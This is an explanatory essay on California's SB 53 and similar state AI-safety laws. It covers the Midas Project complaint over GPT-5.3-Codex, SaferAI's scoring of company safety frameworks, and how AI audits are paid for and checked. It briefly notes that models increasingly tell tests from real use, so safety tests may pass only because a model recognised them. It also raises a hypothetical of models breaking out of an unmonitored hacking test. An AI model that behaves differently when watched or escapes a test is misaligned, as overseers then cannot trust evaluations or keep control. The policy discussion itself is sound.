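Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance document for these laws, separate from their better-known voluntary policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could exceed or differ from the law's requirements.

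One would expect companies to do this if precise promises had become risky. A company can keep an ambitious goal in a document it is free to rewrite, and put only what its lawyers are sure of in the document the state enforces. Two months after Anthropic separated the documents, it removed the commitment to pause from the voluntary one.

But there are innocent reasons for a company to keep its legal framework separate from its own safety policy. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth $1 billion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is concerned with far greater harm, so a model that could help someone kill 200 people is covered by the law but may not be covered by OpenAI's policy. Companies also revise their own policies often, and a lawyer would reasonably want the legal document to change less.

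Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework that SB 53 requires may not protect a company as well as it hopes. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. A voluntary policy fits that description fairly well, whatever its title, so the attorney general could argue that the company must follow both documents.

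Someone could test whether the law has made promises vaguer by comparing each commitment in a company's voluntary policy with its counterpart in the compliance document. If terms like "every six months" repeatedly become "regularly" in the compliance document, legal exposure is the likely reason. If the two documents differ mainly in which risks they cover, that would support the innocent explanation.

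### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the company's first model to rate High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's framework required for models with that rating.

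*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model rated High for cybersecurity could also work alone over long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said its tests had not shown that the model had this ability, and that internal experts agreed.

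The testing is the weakest part of the reply. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model can work alone for long periods and that it relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), also advertises the model's ability to handle "long-running tasks". The report describes a user steering the model as it works, so this doesn't contradict the reply, but it makes the company's confidence less convincing.

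Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan, or changed the plan before the release. The law would have allowed that change, since a developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI said it was clarifying the old wording, not changing it. If that is right, the law did not require it to publish a justification.

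When Nolan asked about the complaint in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, so the Midas Project can't ask a judge to decide what the framework meant.

A ruling could encourage vague frameworks whichever side won. If OpenAI won by arguing that its framework was ambiguous, companies would have a reason to keep their frameworks ambiguous. A court could avoid this by reading unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. If OpenAI were fined for breaking a specific rule in its framework about models rated High, other companies might leave such rules out. Preventing that would probably require a law specifying what a framework must contain.

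The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

### Scoring the frameworks

Most companies wrote their existing frameworks before any of these laws took effect, and the frameworks were already vague, so legal exposure can't have made them vague. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

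They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The combined score is the most useful result for a regulator, since a company can't easily claim that a promise is impossible when a competitor has already made it. The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow from older industries. But 54% is probably a little high, because the scoring involves judgment, and taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion favors those that raters mistakenly set too high.

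Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores were to be expected in such a young field, but the areas where the frameworks did worst are more worrying. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. The frameworks concentrate on a few known categories, such as biological weapons and hacking, so a company can follow its own framework fully without looking for other risks. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many left important decisions open with phrases like "may consider", and several allowed themselves to judge a risk relative to what competitors were doing.

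These scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. They also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Anthropic got the highest score, but nobody could have learned from its policy that some of its classifiers were off for eleven months. The scores can also understate what a company does. OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents, but got no credit for this because its framework did not clearly require it.

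If regulators or customers began to rely on such scores, the scores would probably become less informative because of Goodhart's law. Each company would write a paragraph about each of the 65 criteria, and only some of the new promises would be real.

Other ratings are meant to include companies' conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six areas, with many of the indicators unrelated to frameworks. No company got better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. But the institute relies on public information and on what companies choose to tell it, so it can't observe what happens inside a company any better than other outsiders can.

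In *International AI Safety Report* (2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few governments were beginning to make some of them legal requirements. Malcolm Murray worked on both this report and the SaferAI study, so the two aren't fully independent. Bengio and colleagues also found that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use. An outsider who repeated a company's safety tests might therefore get the same reassuring result only because the model recognized that it was being tested.

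### The case for these laws

A weak standard can still improve the companies that were doing least, as it did for the careless firm in the earlier example of two firms and a certificate. Before 2026 a large developer could publish no framework, or publish one and quietly delete it. California law now forbids both. It is less certain that the law covers the companies with the worst frameworks. Cohere, for example, is much smaller than the leading developers and may fall below the law's thresholds for revenue and computing power.

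SB 53 also addresses one of SaferAI's complaints. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, and that outsiders often couldn't tell a sensible revision from a retreat. A large developer in California must now publish its reasons for any important change to its safety framework. The reasons may be poor, but journalists and investors can read them, and someone inside the company has to sign off on them.

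A legal duty can also be enforced. If GPT-5.3-Codex had come out two months earlier, the Midas Project could have complained only that OpenAI had broken a voluntary policy. The attorney general can now compare the company's published framework with what it did, and ask a court for a penalty.

The best evidence of a violation will usually be inside the company, so SB 53's whistleblower protections are among its more valuable parts. A developer can't retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation or a serious danger, and must provide an anonymous way to report one internally. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who happened to notice that a test was running without monitoring might not be covered.

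States can tighten these laws, and some already have. California's governor described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York then tripled the maximum fine for repeat violations, and Illinois added audits a little over nine months after SB 53 was signed. From 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and companies it covers. Holden Karnofsky had hoped governments would do roughly this.

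The voluntary accord could also make laws less likely. Federal law can override SB 53, and Trump has resisted new safety rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him comparing the accord to a constitution and calling it "a form of protection". A politician who opposes a law could point to the accord and say that the companies already have auditors. But according to the accord itself, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws.

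### Who hires the auditor

In Gujarat, pollution audits became much more honest when factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors and somebody repeated a sample of the readings. Illinois has adopted only part of this. From 2028, the developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, as PCI DSS assessors do.

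The provisions for checking the auditor's work are weaker. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the developer must publish the report with redactions and send the state a redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years, and the attorney general could probably demand it in a lawsuit. There is no equivalent of Gujarat's unannounced second visit. The developer may also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents. That would leave a second auditor with little to re-examine, though the restriction is understandable when the documents describe how to build or steal a valuable model.

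Any weakness in the framework also weakens the audit. The auditor must say whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, which mainly means whether it followed its own framework. Suppose a framework promises to monitor internal tests "where appropriate", and managers decide that a test of hacking ability doesn't need monitoring. An honest auditor would have to report that the company complied, even if the models then broke out of the test. But the law also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the people in charge of safety have real authority. A good auditor could use that assessment to comment on the substance of the company's safety practices.

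Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Such standards cover how to collect evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but they can't yet specify how much monitoring a dangerous model needs, because developers and researchers are still working that out.

Illinois also lets a state agency publish a list of compliant developers, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Customers could easily mistake it for a list of safe developers. The agency could reduce this problem by printing next to each name what the auditor did and didn't examine.

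The White House accord has even less detail about who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them, but the objection is right. A company that wanted only to meet the December deadline could hire a friendly firm to do a narrow audit.

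The accord also requires companies to hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards that the auditor will check. A company might sensibly ask its new auditor to help write the standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own work, one of the conflicts Desai warns about.

Some of the firms that audit AI developers may come from the SOC 2 business. Latham & Watkins suggest that developers consider firms with that experience, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers have seldom run a formal audit. Desai describes a new product, from the accountants' institute and a company called AIUC, that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent retesting would fix one weakness of a yearly certificate, but it would not stop buyers from shopping for the quickest and cheapest report, which is what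 accountants say went wrong with SOC 2.

Illinois could copy more of the Gujarat system by building on the fee it will already charge large developers to cover the cost of running the law. It could raise the fee, use it to pay the auditors, and assign auditors to companies itself. It could also pay a second team to redo a small, randomly chosen part of each audit with full access to the evidence. The main obstacle is probably a shortage of qualified auditors. Gujarat's regulator had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, while only a few organizations could examine a frontier developer today, and some of them already work for the companies they would have to audit.
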